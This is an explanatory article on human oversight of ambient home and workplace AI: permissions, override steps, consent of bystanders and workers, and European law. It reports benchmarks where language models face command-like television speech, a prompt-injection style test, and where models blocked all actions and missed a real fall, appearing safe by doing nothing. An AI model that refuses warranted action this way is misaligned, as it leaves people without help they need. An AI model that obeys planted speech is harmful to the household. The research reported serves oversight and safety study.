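# How people notice, question and override decisions made by ambient AI systems

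## What ambient systems decide, and why oversight of them is difficult

Ambient AI systems sense a space, such as a home, an office or a hospital ward, and act in it without waiting for a command. They change the heating, dim the lights, raise an alarm when someone seems to have fallen, or draft the notes of a medical consultation. Overseeing such a system means being able to notice what it did, find out why, and stop or reverse it. This is difficult mostly because nobody asked for the action.

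One afternoon in 2012, a software developer in Arizona was working at home when the house began to get hot, and he did not know why. When he checked the thermostat, it showed about 80 °F (27 °C). It had switched itself to "away", its mode for an empty house. He set it back to 73 °F (23 °C) and turned the automatic feature off. He recorded the episode in a diary he kept for Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), a study of the Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning.

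### Sensing, inferring, acting

The Nest thermostat's wall unit contained a motion sensor with a limited range. After about two hours without detecting movement, the software treated the house as empty and changed the setpoint, the temperature a thermostat is trying to reach, to an energy-saving level. Users could choose that level, but the system decided when to apply it. It could get this wrong even when nothing was broken, because a man at a desk outside the sensor's range produces the same reading as an empty house.

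Every ambient system runs some version of this loop. Schmidt's *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context* (2000) divides it into perception, interpretation, and an application that uses the result. The paper gives an example rule for a handheld computer. If the device is on or in someone's hand, and the sensors indicate that the user has company and is not writing with the pen, a picture covers the notes on the screen after three seconds. The sensors detect these conditions, but the designer guessed in advance that a person with company wants the notes hidden. The three-second delay screens out momentary readings, as the thermostat's two hours do, but it can't correct a wrong guess about what the user wants.

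These guesses rely mostly on implicit input, which is ordinary behaviour that the system treats as information or instruction. Schmidt's example is a rubbish bin that scans the bar codes of whatever people throw away and proposes a shopping list. When someone drops in a can just to get rid of it, the bin's software records a possible purchase, even if the person hated the contents. Invocation, by contrast, is an explicit request for a result, such as a spoken command or a button press.

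People who realise that a system is monitoring their behaviour may start changing what they do to influence it. Even after turning the away feature off, the developer in Arizona walked past his thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. He could not tell whether this had any effect.

### What a request gives the person who makes it

Someone who presses a button to lower the heating knows a change is coming, has a reason to check that it happened, and can decide against it before pressing. Designers don't have to provide any of this, because it comes with making a request. It is all missing when a system acts unprompted. The developer had no warning, no reason to look at the thermostat until he was uncomfortable, and no chance to decline.

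People can lose oversight of a system gradually. Ju and Leifer's *The Design of Implicit Interactions* describes seven versions of one task, installing the add-on that a web browser needs to play an animation. In the first, the user notices the problem, works out the cause, and finds and installs the add-on by hand. In the next two, either the user diagnoses the problem and tells the browser to do the rest, or the browser reports the problem and the user installs the add-on. In the fourth, the browser offers to install the add-on and waits for the user to agree. In the fifth, it announces the installation while carrying it out, and in the sixth, it installs the add-on silently in the background. In the seventh, the browser installed the add-on long ago in case the user ever wanted it.

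The user does equally little in the fifth and sixth versions, but Ju and Leifer point out that the silent installation leaves no opportunity to oversee the task or cancel it. A designer can restore some of the opportunity that invocation used to provide by having the system make an offer or at least an announcement. Both take some of the person's attention, which ambient computing was originally meant to save.

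### The ideal of disappearance, and the reply to it

Mark Weiser's 1991 paper *The Computer for the 21st Century* described a future with hundreds of small networked computers in every room. Weiser, who worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wanted people to stop noticing these machines. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," he wrote. Drawing on psychology, he argued that people stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough, which frees their attention for other things. A passer-by, for example, takes in a street sign without consciously reading it. He also gave the example of a car whose repair manual listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids. A driver who concentrated might notice each time they activated one, but would gain nothing by it.

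Weiser's car example supports less than he wanted it to. The driver still activates the car's motors, but no longer notices them because making those requests has become habitual. A motor that opened a window because a sensor reading suggested the driver might like some air would be acting without a request, and the example doesn't show that people could safely ignore it.

In Weiser's sketch of daily life, some systems wait for a person before they act. When a woman called Sal rolls restlessly before waking, her alarm clock quietly asks "Coffee?", and she mumbles yes. Later, the computers in her office prepare to log her in as she enters the building, but do not finish until she reaches the room. Other systems in his vision act without waiting. Electronic badges open doors, phone calls are forwarded to wherever people are in the building, and appointment diaries are filled in from records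 of who was where. Weiser warned that one rogue device could record everything that happened in a room. He stressed cryptography as the remedy. It can keep outsiders away from the data, but it does not show the occupant what the system has just done.

Ten years later, two researchers at the same centre, Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards, argued the opposite in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). Their stated target was a software framework by Dey, Salber and Abowd that kept sensing and inference separate from the applications that acted on them, but their argument applies just as well to Weiser's ideal. They argued that sensors cannot detect, and software cannot infer, some of what determines the right action. An air-conditioning system can measure a room's temperature but cannot tell that the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it and whether she has just come back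 from a run. A system that acts on inferences about people must therefore be able to show them what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Bellotti and Edwards called this intelligibility, though legibility is a plainer word for it.

They turned the requirement into four design principles:

- Tell people what the system can do and what it currently takes the situation to be.
- Give feedback, both about what an action will do and about what has been done.
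- Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly where people share information that is not public.
- Leave control with the person an action affects, above all where interests conflict.

Bellotti and Edwards anticipated the objection that a system which always defers to people is either useless or a nuisance. They pointed to automatic correction in Microsoft Word, which they say infuriated people less because it acted than because it was so hard to stop or correct. A system should defer more when it has more doubt about what the person wants. If the doubt is slight, it can act, provided the person has an effective way to correct it. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices.

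By that rule, Weiser's alarm clock is well designed, since restlessness is weak evidence of wanting coffee. The thermostat acted first and left the owner to correct it, which is defensible when a guess is usually right and easy to reverse. The developer could correct it quickly once he was standing in front of it, but nothing prompted him to go there before the house was hot.

Bellotti and Edwards also predicted that systems relying on elaborate machine interpretation of simple data were "destined to fail". This was wrong as a market forecast, since Yang and Newman describe the Nest as a reasonably successful product. The disagreement with Weiser is about how dependable the inferences are. If a system's guesses about people were as reliable as a starter motor, monitoring it would be wasted effort. Bellotti and Edwards thought such guesses could never be that reliable, because people improvise.

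### Two gaps

That view of people came from Lucy Suchman, also at PARC. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), she analysed first-time users of a photocopier with a built-in help system that was meant to track what they were doing. She set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it.

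In one session, users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The display told them to place all their originals in the document handler, but they put in only page one. The machine could detect only that the handler wasn't empty, so it moved on to the next instruction, which the users took as a sign that they had done the right thing. After it printed four copies of page one, one of them swapped in page two for the next run. The machine was still on the last step of the first run, waiting for someone to remove the original, so the users and the machine were now waiting for each other. Neither had any information that could trace the problem back to the original mistake.

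Yang and Newman summarise Suchman's analysis as two problems. The machine has little access to the user's actions and circumstances, and the user struggles to recognise the machine's limits. The copier is in some ways an easier case than the Arizona thermostat. Its users had come to it on purpose, were looking at a display, and were talking aloud about what they thought was happening. The thermostat relied on one motion sensor, and its owner was busy with something else.

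### Who is affected, and who holds the controls

The phrase "the user" is misleading for a system that acts on a whole room, because several kinds of people may be present and the controls usually belong to whoever bought the system or runs the building.

| Person | Usual relation to the system | Controls they usually hold |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Chose it, installed it, holds the account | Settings, schedule, app, off switch |
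| Co-resident | Lives with it every day | The wall unit or light switch, sometimes the app |
| Visitor | Comes within range of its sensors for a few hours | Whatever the host points out |
| Worker | Works in a building that an employer or manager has equipped | A local switch, if there is one |
| Resident in care | Lives under sensors meant to protect them | Few or none |
| Patient | Speaks while an ambient scribe, software that drafts the clinical note, is listening | Can object, but does not operate it |
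| Staff | Answer the alarms and check the drafts | Can silence or edit, seldom reconfigure |
| Remote operator | Runs it from elsewhere, as a utility or monitoring centre does | Can change many sites without seeing any of them |

Many of these people are bystanders, whom the system senses or affects but who neither chose it nor control it. A bystander can live in the house. In each of the 19 households that Yang and Newman studied, one person was mainly in charge of the thermostat, generally whoever had bought and installed it. In 18 households that person was a man, and the researchers had trouble finding women in the role even though they looked for them. The participants were affluent, technically skilled early adopters, so the ratio is weak evidence about homes in general, though the pattern of one person in charge is familiar. One father of two set the schedule by hand because he did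 not want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low.

An ambient system can serve a household poorly even when everyone has equal influence on it. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang reviewed the research in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes* (2014) and concluded that many existing approaches could already work fairly well for one person with steady routines. When several people with different habits share a home, the sensors record a mix of those habits, and the system's response will probably suit none of them.

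Ambient systems also record bystanders in workplaces, and even experts may not notice. A researcher who co-wrote *Intelligibility and Accountability* took part in evaluating an experimental system at a Xerox laboratory. The system recorded people's activities and made inferences about them, often wrong ones, without giving them any feedback. She was surprised to learn that it had been tracking her movements since before she volunteered.

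### What an override requires

An override is a human action that stops, replaces or reverses what the system did. Pressing the override button comes late in the process, after the person has noticed the decision and questioned it.

1. **Notice the effect.** A light that goes out is obvious. A temperature that drifts over an hour is not, and the developer noticed only when he was too warm to work comfortably.
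2. **Trace it to the system.** Heat can come from the weather or a failed air conditioner. With several connected products the search is harder. Avdic and Vermeulen (2019), in *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, interviewed a man whose speaker stopped recognising his request for the light in one room. He suspected a software update, but could not tell whether it was to the speaker or the lights.
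3. **Judge it wrong.** This takes some idea of what the system was trying to do. A thermostat that displays its setpoint lets a person in a hot room work out whether the setting is wrong or the cooling has failed.
4. **Find a control that works.** Another of Avdic and Vermeulen's participants was on holiday when his smart speaker turned on the lights at home. He could see on his phone that they were on and had no means of turning them off. They stayed on for a week, and he began to worry about what would happen with an oven.
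5. **Have the change last.** The next pass through the loop may undo the correction. The developer avoided that by disabling the away feature outright. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, and he left the feature off anyway because he no longer trusted it.

Each step depends on the one before, so people cannot correct a larger share of unwanted actions than the share that gets past the hardest step. For example, a prominent off switch does not help a co-resident who thinks the weather is causing the heat.

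## Deciding what the system may do without asking

The simplest way to spare people from having to override the system is to decide in advance which actions it may take without asking. Whoever sets up the system has to decide this separately for each kind of action, because it may be fine for the system to dim a lamp without asking but perhaps never to unlock the front door. Each kind of action can have one of four permissions.

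| Permission | What the person gets | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Nothing, unless they notice the effect | Cheap, easily reversed actions that people nearly always want |
| Act and tell | A message or signal with the action or soon after it | Actions that someone may want to reverse while reversing still helps |
| Ask first | A question, and no action without a yes | Costly or irreversible actions, when someone has time to answer |
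| Never act | Control by explicit request only | Actions that people rarely want, or that do great harm after a careless yes |

Bellotti and Edwards thought a system should defer more as its uncertainty grows. The case for asking is also stronger when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. For example, a system's estimates of whether someone wants the lamp off and whether they want the door unlocked may be equally uncertain, but wrongly unlocking the door could let in a burglar. Urgency counts against asking, since there may be no time for an answer. So does the interruption, which people put up with each time, even when the answer is yes.

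### When a question is worth its cost

These considerations fit into a small calculation, in the spirit of Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed initiative, the sharing of decisions between a person and a program. Let *p* be the chance that the person wants the action, *b* the benefit if they do, *c* the cost if they don't, and *k* the cost of asking. Suppose for now that people always answer correctly and in time. The average value of each course is then:

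- act silently: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- ask first: *pb* − *k*
- do nothing: 0

Asking brings the benefit as often as acting silently does, because a person who wants the action will say yes. The two options differ only in their downsides: acting silently causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*c* through unwanted actions, while asking imposes a burden of *k* every time. The system should therefore act silently when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *k*, and otherwise ask. It should do neither unless the expected benefit, *pb*, exceeds the downside of the chosen option.

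With *p* = 0.9, *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, we can compare a lamp, for which an unwanted action does 2 units of harm, with a door lock, for which it does 100.

| | Act silently | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (*c* = 2) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Door lock (*c* = 100) | −9.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The system should switch the lamp without asking but ask before unlocking the door, even though it has the same confidence in both guesses. Unlocking the door without asking would require confidence above 99.5%, while switching the lamp requires only more than 75%. If confidence about the lamp is between 50% and 75%, the system should ask, and below 50% it should leave the lamp alone.

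Telling people about an action can reduce the harm from a mistake by prompting someone to reverse it early, though it doesn't prevent the mistake. If a message halves the harm from a wrongly switched lamp, from 2 to 1, it reduces the average harm by 0.1, so it is worth sending only if it bothers people less than a fifth as much as a question would. For the lock, suppose a message cuts the harm from 100 to 20. Unwanted unlocking would still cause an average harm of 2, four times the burden of asking, so the message can't replace the question.

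Nobody measures *b*, *c* and *k* in a real home, so the rule is more useful for comparing actions than for exact calculation. It also depends on *p*, which the software has to estimate. If its 90% guesses are right only 70% of the time, switching the lamp without asking is worth 0.1 and asking is worth 0.2, a small difference. But if it is 99.8% certain about the lock and right only 95% of the time, it will open the door without asking, at an average loss of about 4.

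The assumption that people answer correctly is also fragile, because people who get a lot of questions stop reading them and tap yes. If they approve even 5% of the unwanted unlockings, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, so the value of asking falls from 0.4 to −0.1 and doing nothing becomes the best option. The main argument for putting some actions under "never act" is that a confirmation question protects the door only as long as people read it.

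A wrong action may also affect someone whom the calculation leaves out. An office manager who sits elsewhere, and so counts a wrongly dimmed light as a small nuisance, will conclude that the system may dim it silently. The employee at the desk would have entered a different *c*. Even if *c* correctly reflected the effect on the employee, that wouldn't mean the employee had agreed to the dimming.

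### Where people draw the line

In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (2020), Chiang, Chou and colleagues staged such decisions in a laboratory furnished as a living room. They asked 20 people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, to imagine a home assistant that watched them through a ceiling camera and switched on whatever appliance it predicted they wanted. A researcher actually did the switching. Each participant acted out 12 short scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on. The appliance came on early or late, or the wrong one came on, and a notice appeared beforehand, afterwards or not at all. The notices gave a confidence level, such as 20% or "high".

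Participants generally wanted the assistant to ask or at least tell them, and some found silent action frightening. Most wanted it to ask only when its confidence was low, as the rule recommends. They also considered the consequences of a mistake, much as the rule does. One wanted the system to ask before turning on gas or anything else dangerous, but didn't mind if the wrong appliance came on, because he was already walking towards its switch. Another resented having to cross the room to turn one off. Asking could also be useful in a way the rule doesn't cover. One participant said that if he knew the air conditioning was about to start, he could go and close the window.

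Participants forgave many wrong predictions if the action seemed reasonable or potentially useful. One excused a mistake because two remote controls lay side by side. Another, who had wanted the air conditioning but got the television, reasoned that he might have turned on the television next. How much an unwanted action bothers someone therefore depends partly on whether they can see the sense in it. Participants could also accept a mistake when the assistant had stated low confidence, and were most dissatisfied with mistakes made at high confidence. But one participant refused to count a correct action as a success because the assistant had been only 20% sure, and another wondered whether 20% meant it was 80% sure of the opposite.

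People are probably less tolerant of real systems than this study suggests. The researchers assigned participants their intentions, the mistakes had no consequences, and the sessions lasted about 90 minutes. The developer in Arizona, who had to live with his thermostat, turned off its away feature after one hot afternoon.

A few participants saw the convenience of automatic action but disliked it in practice. One called it "quite disrespectful" when the system turned on the television without asking. This is a drawback of acting unprompted even when the guess is right, and the rule doesn't account for it. Barkhuus and Dey found in 2003 that people accept automation even though they feel less in control, so the convenience can evidently outweigh the drawback. A household's continued use of a system is therefore poor evidence that its members feel in charge of it.

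### Danger and false alarms

In an emergency, a system may not have time to ask. *The House That Saves Me?* (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of responding, using a small experimental house with motorised windows and a sliding door. While 48 participants, mostly students, sorted coloured cubes, the house issued simulated warnings of a gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry potting soil. One group carried out the recommended steps by hand. For the second group, the house announced what it would do and did it after 30 seconds unless the participant pressed a button. For the third, the house began at once and, in the more serious cases, offered a button to cancel and undo the action.

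In a study by Henkel and colleagues, participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life, but 37 of the 48 did not want their home to act completely autonomously during a warning. Their sense of control depended on whether they agreed with the action. In the gas leak, the house closed the windows and door, and people felt more in control when it acted immediately than when it waited. In the heat, it opened them, which many people objected to, and they felt more in control when it waited. Henkel and colleagues conclude that a delay helps people keep control when they disagree. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the version with the timer also required a button press before it explained the danger.

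The countdown lies somewhere between telling and asking. The system goes ahead if nobody responds to a countdown, whereas it does nothing if nobody answers a question. In a follow-up study, 16 people aged 19 to 67 watched videos of the house and said whether they would prefer the countdown or the question. Eight chose the countdown, five chose the question, and three could not decide. One who favoured the countdown imagined lying unconscious on the floor during a fire, unable to consent. One of the undecided worried that the person giving consent might be their seven-year-old son.

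A countdown protects only people who are home and awake to use it. Anyone asleep or away misses the 30 seconds, so the house has in effect acted silently. Participants drew opposite conclusions from this. One wanted to forbid certain actions while she was out. Another wanted the house always to ask when someone was home, but to act without consent if there was urgent danger and nobody was home.

The researchers also asked how long a system should wait before acting on a suspected hazard. The median answers were:

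| Suspected hazard | Action | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Close the windows | 7.5 seconds |
| Poor air quality | Turn on the air conditioning | 1 minute |
| Fire | Turn on the sprinklers | 2 minutes |
| Poor air quality | Buy a new air filter | 24 hours |

Participants wanted the house to wait longer before turning on sprinklers, which would soak the furniture, than before cooling a stuffy room, even though fire is the more urgent hazard. Their preferred delays for the sprinklers ranged from none to 15 minutes. They were also more willing to accept errors with lights or ventilation than with sprinklers or calls to the emergency services.

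Much of this caution came from worry about false alarms. One participant had lived in a dormitory where automatic shutters woke them at six every morning, supposedly to save energy. Others noted that a protective action can do harm even when the alarm is real. For example, turning off the lights to save power during an outage may cause someone to fall. Another participant liked the idea of undoing false alarms automatically, but realised that this might reopen the doors in the middle of the night and suggested limiting it to the first hour.

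The dangers were simulated, so the waiting times are better evidence of how people rank actions than of what they would want in a real fire. The ranking is still useful to anyone setting permissions. A single permission for "fire" would be too broad, because closing a window and flooding a room need different permissions.

### Leaving the judgment to a language model

In newer home assistants, a language model may decide whether a scene calls for action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that judgment in *PromptShield Home*, using video clips they acted out in a home. For each clip, a model had to choose whether to execute a proposed action, block it or ask the user. Some clips contained television speech or on-screen text that resembled a command. Others showed a real fall, or a yoga pose that a detector might mistake for one.

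Only 3 of the 17 clips called for action, so a program that never acts would be right on 82% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted unwarranted actions and missed actions separately. They estimated that conventional detectors, which respond to a wake word, a posture or a piece of text, would have acted on all 17 clips, but they based this on each scene's script and did not run actual detectors.

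The language models made the opposite mistake, failing to act when action was needed. Of the nine configurations tested, some of which had several models voting or taking different roles, eight carried out none of the three necessary actions, and all nine missed the real fall. The configuration with the highest score, 82%, blocked everything. Another model, which processed sound as well as video, asked the user in 82% to 100% of the clips. But its decisions changed in 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated a test with different random sampling, so its frequent asking is weak evidence of caution.

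Accuracy is a bad measure here because it gives every mistake the same weight. In the rule, *b* is very large for a fall alarm, so even a fairly small chance of a fall justifies at least a question. The test shows that a system can appear safe in the results by doing nothing, but it provides less evidence about when to ask, since a question was an acceptable answer in only one clip. It also can't show how the strongest current models would do, because it used 17 staged scenes and models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, which are small for 2026.

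*SMH-Bench* (2026) is a closer test of the decision to ask. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, though these begin with a spoken or written request. In 150 of them, the request is ambiguous. The model should look for the missing detail in the state of the home or the conversation, and ask if it isn't there. If it is told to heat up someone's lunch in the oven, it should ask for how long, and start once the user has answered "five minutes". When a user complains that the room is too dark, the lights and curtains may make the remedy clear enough that the model doesn't need to ask.

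Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 73% of the ambiguous requests when it had to respond in one step from a full description of the home, and 92% when it could look up the state of devices and act in stages. In the one-step version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 46 tasks where it should have asked, and asked needlessly in 14. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to ask in 25 and asked needlessly in 60. All three companies have since released newer models, but the difference is a reason to set permissions outside the model. An owner who lets the model decide when to ask gets whichever tendency it has, and an update may change it.

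People can also ask a system to act on its own later. One task in *SMH-Bench* asks for a rule that turns off the entrance hall light after 15 minutes with no motion in the kitchen. The best result on tasks of this kind was 71%. A mistaken rule repeats its error every time it is triggered, whereas a mistake in a single command happens once, in front of the person who gave it. Showing the owner the finished rule and asking for approval before it first runs would be a sensible precaution.

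### What Alexa and Gemini for Home do unprompted

Amazon's feature for unprompted help, Hunches, is on by default and makes suggestions, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Alexa will act on a hunch without asking, for example by turning off the lights when the owner is away or asleep, only if someone has set up automatic actions. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* explains that the owner can then allow or forbid these actions separately for lights, for plugs and switches, and for groups of devices. Automatic grouping, which sorts devices into those groups, is on by default.

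The system usually starts by asking first, and the owner can then let it take some actions without asking. This arrangement goes back at least to Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020), which describes customers opting in. It also describes how Amazon gave manufacturers a way to coordinate Alexa with a thermostat's own automation, so that customers could know which was in control.

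The two help pages are undated and don't mention Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant, so Alexa+ may have different defaults. Amazon (2026) reports that customers who upgrade to Alexa+ set up twice as many Routines, which are automations they define themselves. A Routine runs without a new request, but the customer has at least chosen what it does.

Google's counterpart is Gemini for Home, whose voice assistant was still in early access in late November 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more*). Households have to opt in, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. Subscribers to the most expensive plan can then get AI-written notifications and a daily summary of what their cameras recorded, neither of which operates devices. The page gives no general default for operating devices without being asked.

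Other Google features do act. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes a 2026 update that lets people create automations triggered by what a camera detects. The current Nest thermostat learns which temperatures people choose and when they come home, and adjusts its schedule to match. According to Google's *The Nest Learning Thermostat is smarter and sleeker than ever*, owners can let the thermostat apply its energy-saving suggestions automatically, or accept or reject them in an app. This setting can differ between homes, so anyone checking a household's oversight needs to look up which option is active.

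A single opt-in to Gemini for Home covers every eligible device in the home, including devices the household adds later, although some features need enabling individually. This is convenient, but Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of AI agents that keep information between sessions, that stored preferences and permissions can shape later actions long after they have stopped fitting the situation. The next device may well be a door lock, since Alexander (2026), in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, announced keyless entry among that November's updates. A household that agreed to the assistant when it owned only a speaker and some lamps had no reason to consider the risk of an unlocked door, and should set its permissions again when it adds a lock.

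## Getting agreement from everyone in the space

The person who sets a system's permissions is usually also deciding for others, such as a babysitter or the person at the next desk, and setting the permissions carefully doesn't replace getting their agreement.

### What makes agreement valid

Medicine, research ethics and data protection law set much the same conditions for valid consent. People must know what they are agreeing to and be able to understand and weigh it. They must also be free to refuse without punishment and to change their minds later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

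These conditions are hard to meet in a shared room, starting with the need for everyone to be informed. The person who installed the system has at least seen the app, but everyone else sees a plastic disc on the ceiling and can't tell by looking whether it detects smoke, movement or speech, or what the software infers from the readings. Even a full explanation can go out of date, because a manufacturer can add functions through a software update years after a household agreed to the device. For example, someone who agreed to a motion sensor that turns off the lights has not agreed to a record of when each person gets up at night.

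Most adults in a home or an office have the capacity to decide, but young children and some people with dementia do not, so someone else has to decide for them.

Freedom to refuse is hard to provide in a shared space because a ceiling sensor can't leave out the one person who objects. If one of four flatmates says no, either nobody gets the system or the objector has to put up with it. The only way to refuse may be to leave, which would mean missing an evening for a dinner guest but could mean losing a home for a tenant. Waiting for everyone to agree also becomes impractical as the group grows. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing and decides independently, all four members of a household will agree 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but all 20 people in an open-plan office will agree only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). So an employer who reports that everyone in a large office consented may well have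 made it hard to say no.

Refusing is even harder for people who are paid to be in the space. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely consent to an employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

A flatmate who wants to withdraw consent often has to ask the account holder to switch the sensor off, and the account holder may be the person whose monitoring they object to. Switching it off also doesn't erase existing recordings or undo what the software has learned from them.

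### What households do with finer controls

An app could give each occupant an account with its own rights. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built one for Samsung's SmartThings platform, which at the time gave every additional user full administrator rights. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 participants, used the app for about a month. It could restrict people in four ways:

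- **By role.** Each person was an administrator, a child or a guest, and only administrators could change the settings.
- **By location.** A person could operate a device only from nearby, or only while at home. Small Bluetooth transmitters told the app which room a phone was in.
- **By supervision.** Someone who was normally barred from a device could use it while an authorised person was close by.
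- **By request.** Someone who was barred could ask, and the app would send the question to a person with more rights.

Most households tried these restrictions in the first few days and then settled on the loosest settings. Only one household kept any limits on who could operate a device. Its three flatmates each reserved control of the smart light in her own bedroom. One flatmate called this comforting, although none of them ever tried to switch another's light.

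Participants most often left the restrictions off out of trust. They also found letting everyone turn off a forgotten light from elsewhere more useful than preventing the occasional prank. Complexity also deterred some people. When participants asked for location rules that differed by person, the number of options for each device rose from three to three per person, which would make 210 options in a home with five people and 14 devices.

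One mother had asked for those personal rules so that her nanny could operate the devices only while in the house. Zeng and Roesner updated the app for her, but she never added the nanny because she thought it was too much effort. She gave her husband the child role after he caused confusion by pairing some devices more than once. In another home, a participant's mother-in-law used an Amazon Echo speaker instead of the app, and her voice commands bypassed all of the app's restrictions.

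The participants were cooperative families and flatmates who had volunteered and chosen their own devices, so their lack of interest in such limits doesn't show that other households don't need them. The controls also didn't secure everyone's consent, because they determined who could operate a device but didn't let anyone refuse to be sensed.

For *Exploring privacy implications of awareness and control mechanisms in smart home devices*, Tabassum and Lipford watched 21 people configure a smart doorbell and a smart lock for the first time in a laboratory, and interviewed 18 owners of such devices by phone, in late 2019. All the doorbell owners had adjusted the area or sensitivity of motion detection, and five sometimes paused or scheduled notifications. They did this mainly to be bothered less. Owners and newcomers seldom changed a default unless it interfered with something they wanted the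 device to do. Only two owners regularly deleted recordings, and some assumed that the company would keep copies anyway. Three owners shared a device with relatives by giving out their account password, because that was easier than using the sharing menu.

These adjustments help the owner more than they help passers-by. Narrowing the motion area changes what triggers a recording, but the camera still films everything in view once it starts. Muting notifications doesn't stop the recording and leaves the owner less aware of it. One owner learned about a neighbour's new truck because the doorbell picked up the neighbour discussing loans on the phone in his own backyard. The owner acknowledged that the neighbour had never consented. Several other owners worried about filming bystanders, but Tabassum and Lipford found no owner who had done anything to limit it.

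The newcomers were more considerate, at least in what they said they would do. Seven wanted to be able to pause the recording, for example when children were playing in the yard. One would have turned it off while hosting an event, because guests might not feel welcome on camera. Some of these good intentions would probably fade, because the newcomers were only imagining life with the device, while the owners had already got used to it.

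### A feature that owners did not switch on

If owners rarely change defaults, a manufacturer that turns on a new feature by default decides for most of them. Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, did this with Search Party, which it introduced in late 2025. When someone reports a lost dog in Ring's app, software searches footage from nearby outdoor cameras for a similar-looking dog. If it finds one, the camera's owner gets an alert and can choose whether to share the clip. Ring turned the search on by default for outdoor cameras with a subscription.

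Many people first heard of Search Party from an advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and the reaction was hostile. Critics, including the US senator Ed Markey, saw it as a step towards mass surveillance, since a network of cameras that can look for a dog might later look for a person. Within days, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras to police forces, but kept Search Party.

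Ring asked owners for permission to share a clip, but only after its software had already searched their footage. People walking past the camera had no say in the search or the sharing. Owners who had bought a doorbell to see who was at the door now also played a small part in a neighbourhood search system, without buying or installing anything new.

### When refusing could cost a job

Consent means least when the person being sensed depends on the person who installed the sensor. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) studied Jordanian households that employ maids, nurses and babysitters. They reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the earlier group. The interviewees included workers, employers, regulators, labour lawyers and activists. Jordan introduced a data protection law in 2023,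 between the two rounds.

Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrants, subject to a sponsorship system called *kafala*. They can't resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval. A live-in worker who objects to a camera may therefore risk losing her wages, her housing and her right to stay in the country.

In 2022, employers mostly justified their cameras on grounds of safety and trust. By 2025, interviewees were more aware of data protection, and employers had started to cite Jordan's privacy law in their own favour. One argued that it did not say they couldn't use cameras. Another said that if it didn't prohibit cameras inside his home, he had the right to use them as he saw fit. Albayaydh and colleagues call this the compliance paradox: a law meant to protect privacy raised awareness of privacy but also gave employers a new justification for monitoring.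 The law includes rules on consent but doesn't clearly define how they apply inside a home. "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there," one worker said. A labour law expert said there was a law but no one checked whether it was followed.

Workers also pushed back less openly in 2025 than three years earlier. By then many homes had several connected devices instead of a single camera, and one maid described acting for the camera, conscious even of how long she paused. An activist thought apparent acceptance was often a way to survive. This also happens outside *kafala*. The worker who told the researchers "I cannot say anything" was a Jordanian man who worked part-time as a nurse.

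The interviews can't establish that the law caused these changes, because employers also acquired more devices over the same period and 12 of the 28 people interviewed in 2025 were new to the study. The employers and workers in that round also came from different homes, so their accounts can't be compared within a household. The narrower finding that some employers now use the law as a justification has firmer support, because those employers said so themselves. The study gives anyone checking whether a household has consent a good reason not to treat a worker's silence as agreement.

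### The household exemption in European law

The GDPR, the European data protection law, also exempts individuals who handle data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, people might need a legal basis for keeping an address book or photographing a birthday party. But with it, a parent who reads the motion log of a teenager's bedroom, or a man who checks when his wife came home, generally has no duty under the GDPR to inform the person being monitored or ask for their consent.

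The exemption has limits. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after repeated attacks on his family's home. It filmed the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and the recordings helped the police to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the legality of the recordings. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under an earlier directive with the same exemption, that using a camera that covered public space was not a purely household activity. Ryneš therefore had to comply with data protection law, though he could still argue that protecting his family and property was a legitimate reason to film. By the same reasoning, the exemption probably covers a camera in a hallway but not a video doorbell that films the pavement.

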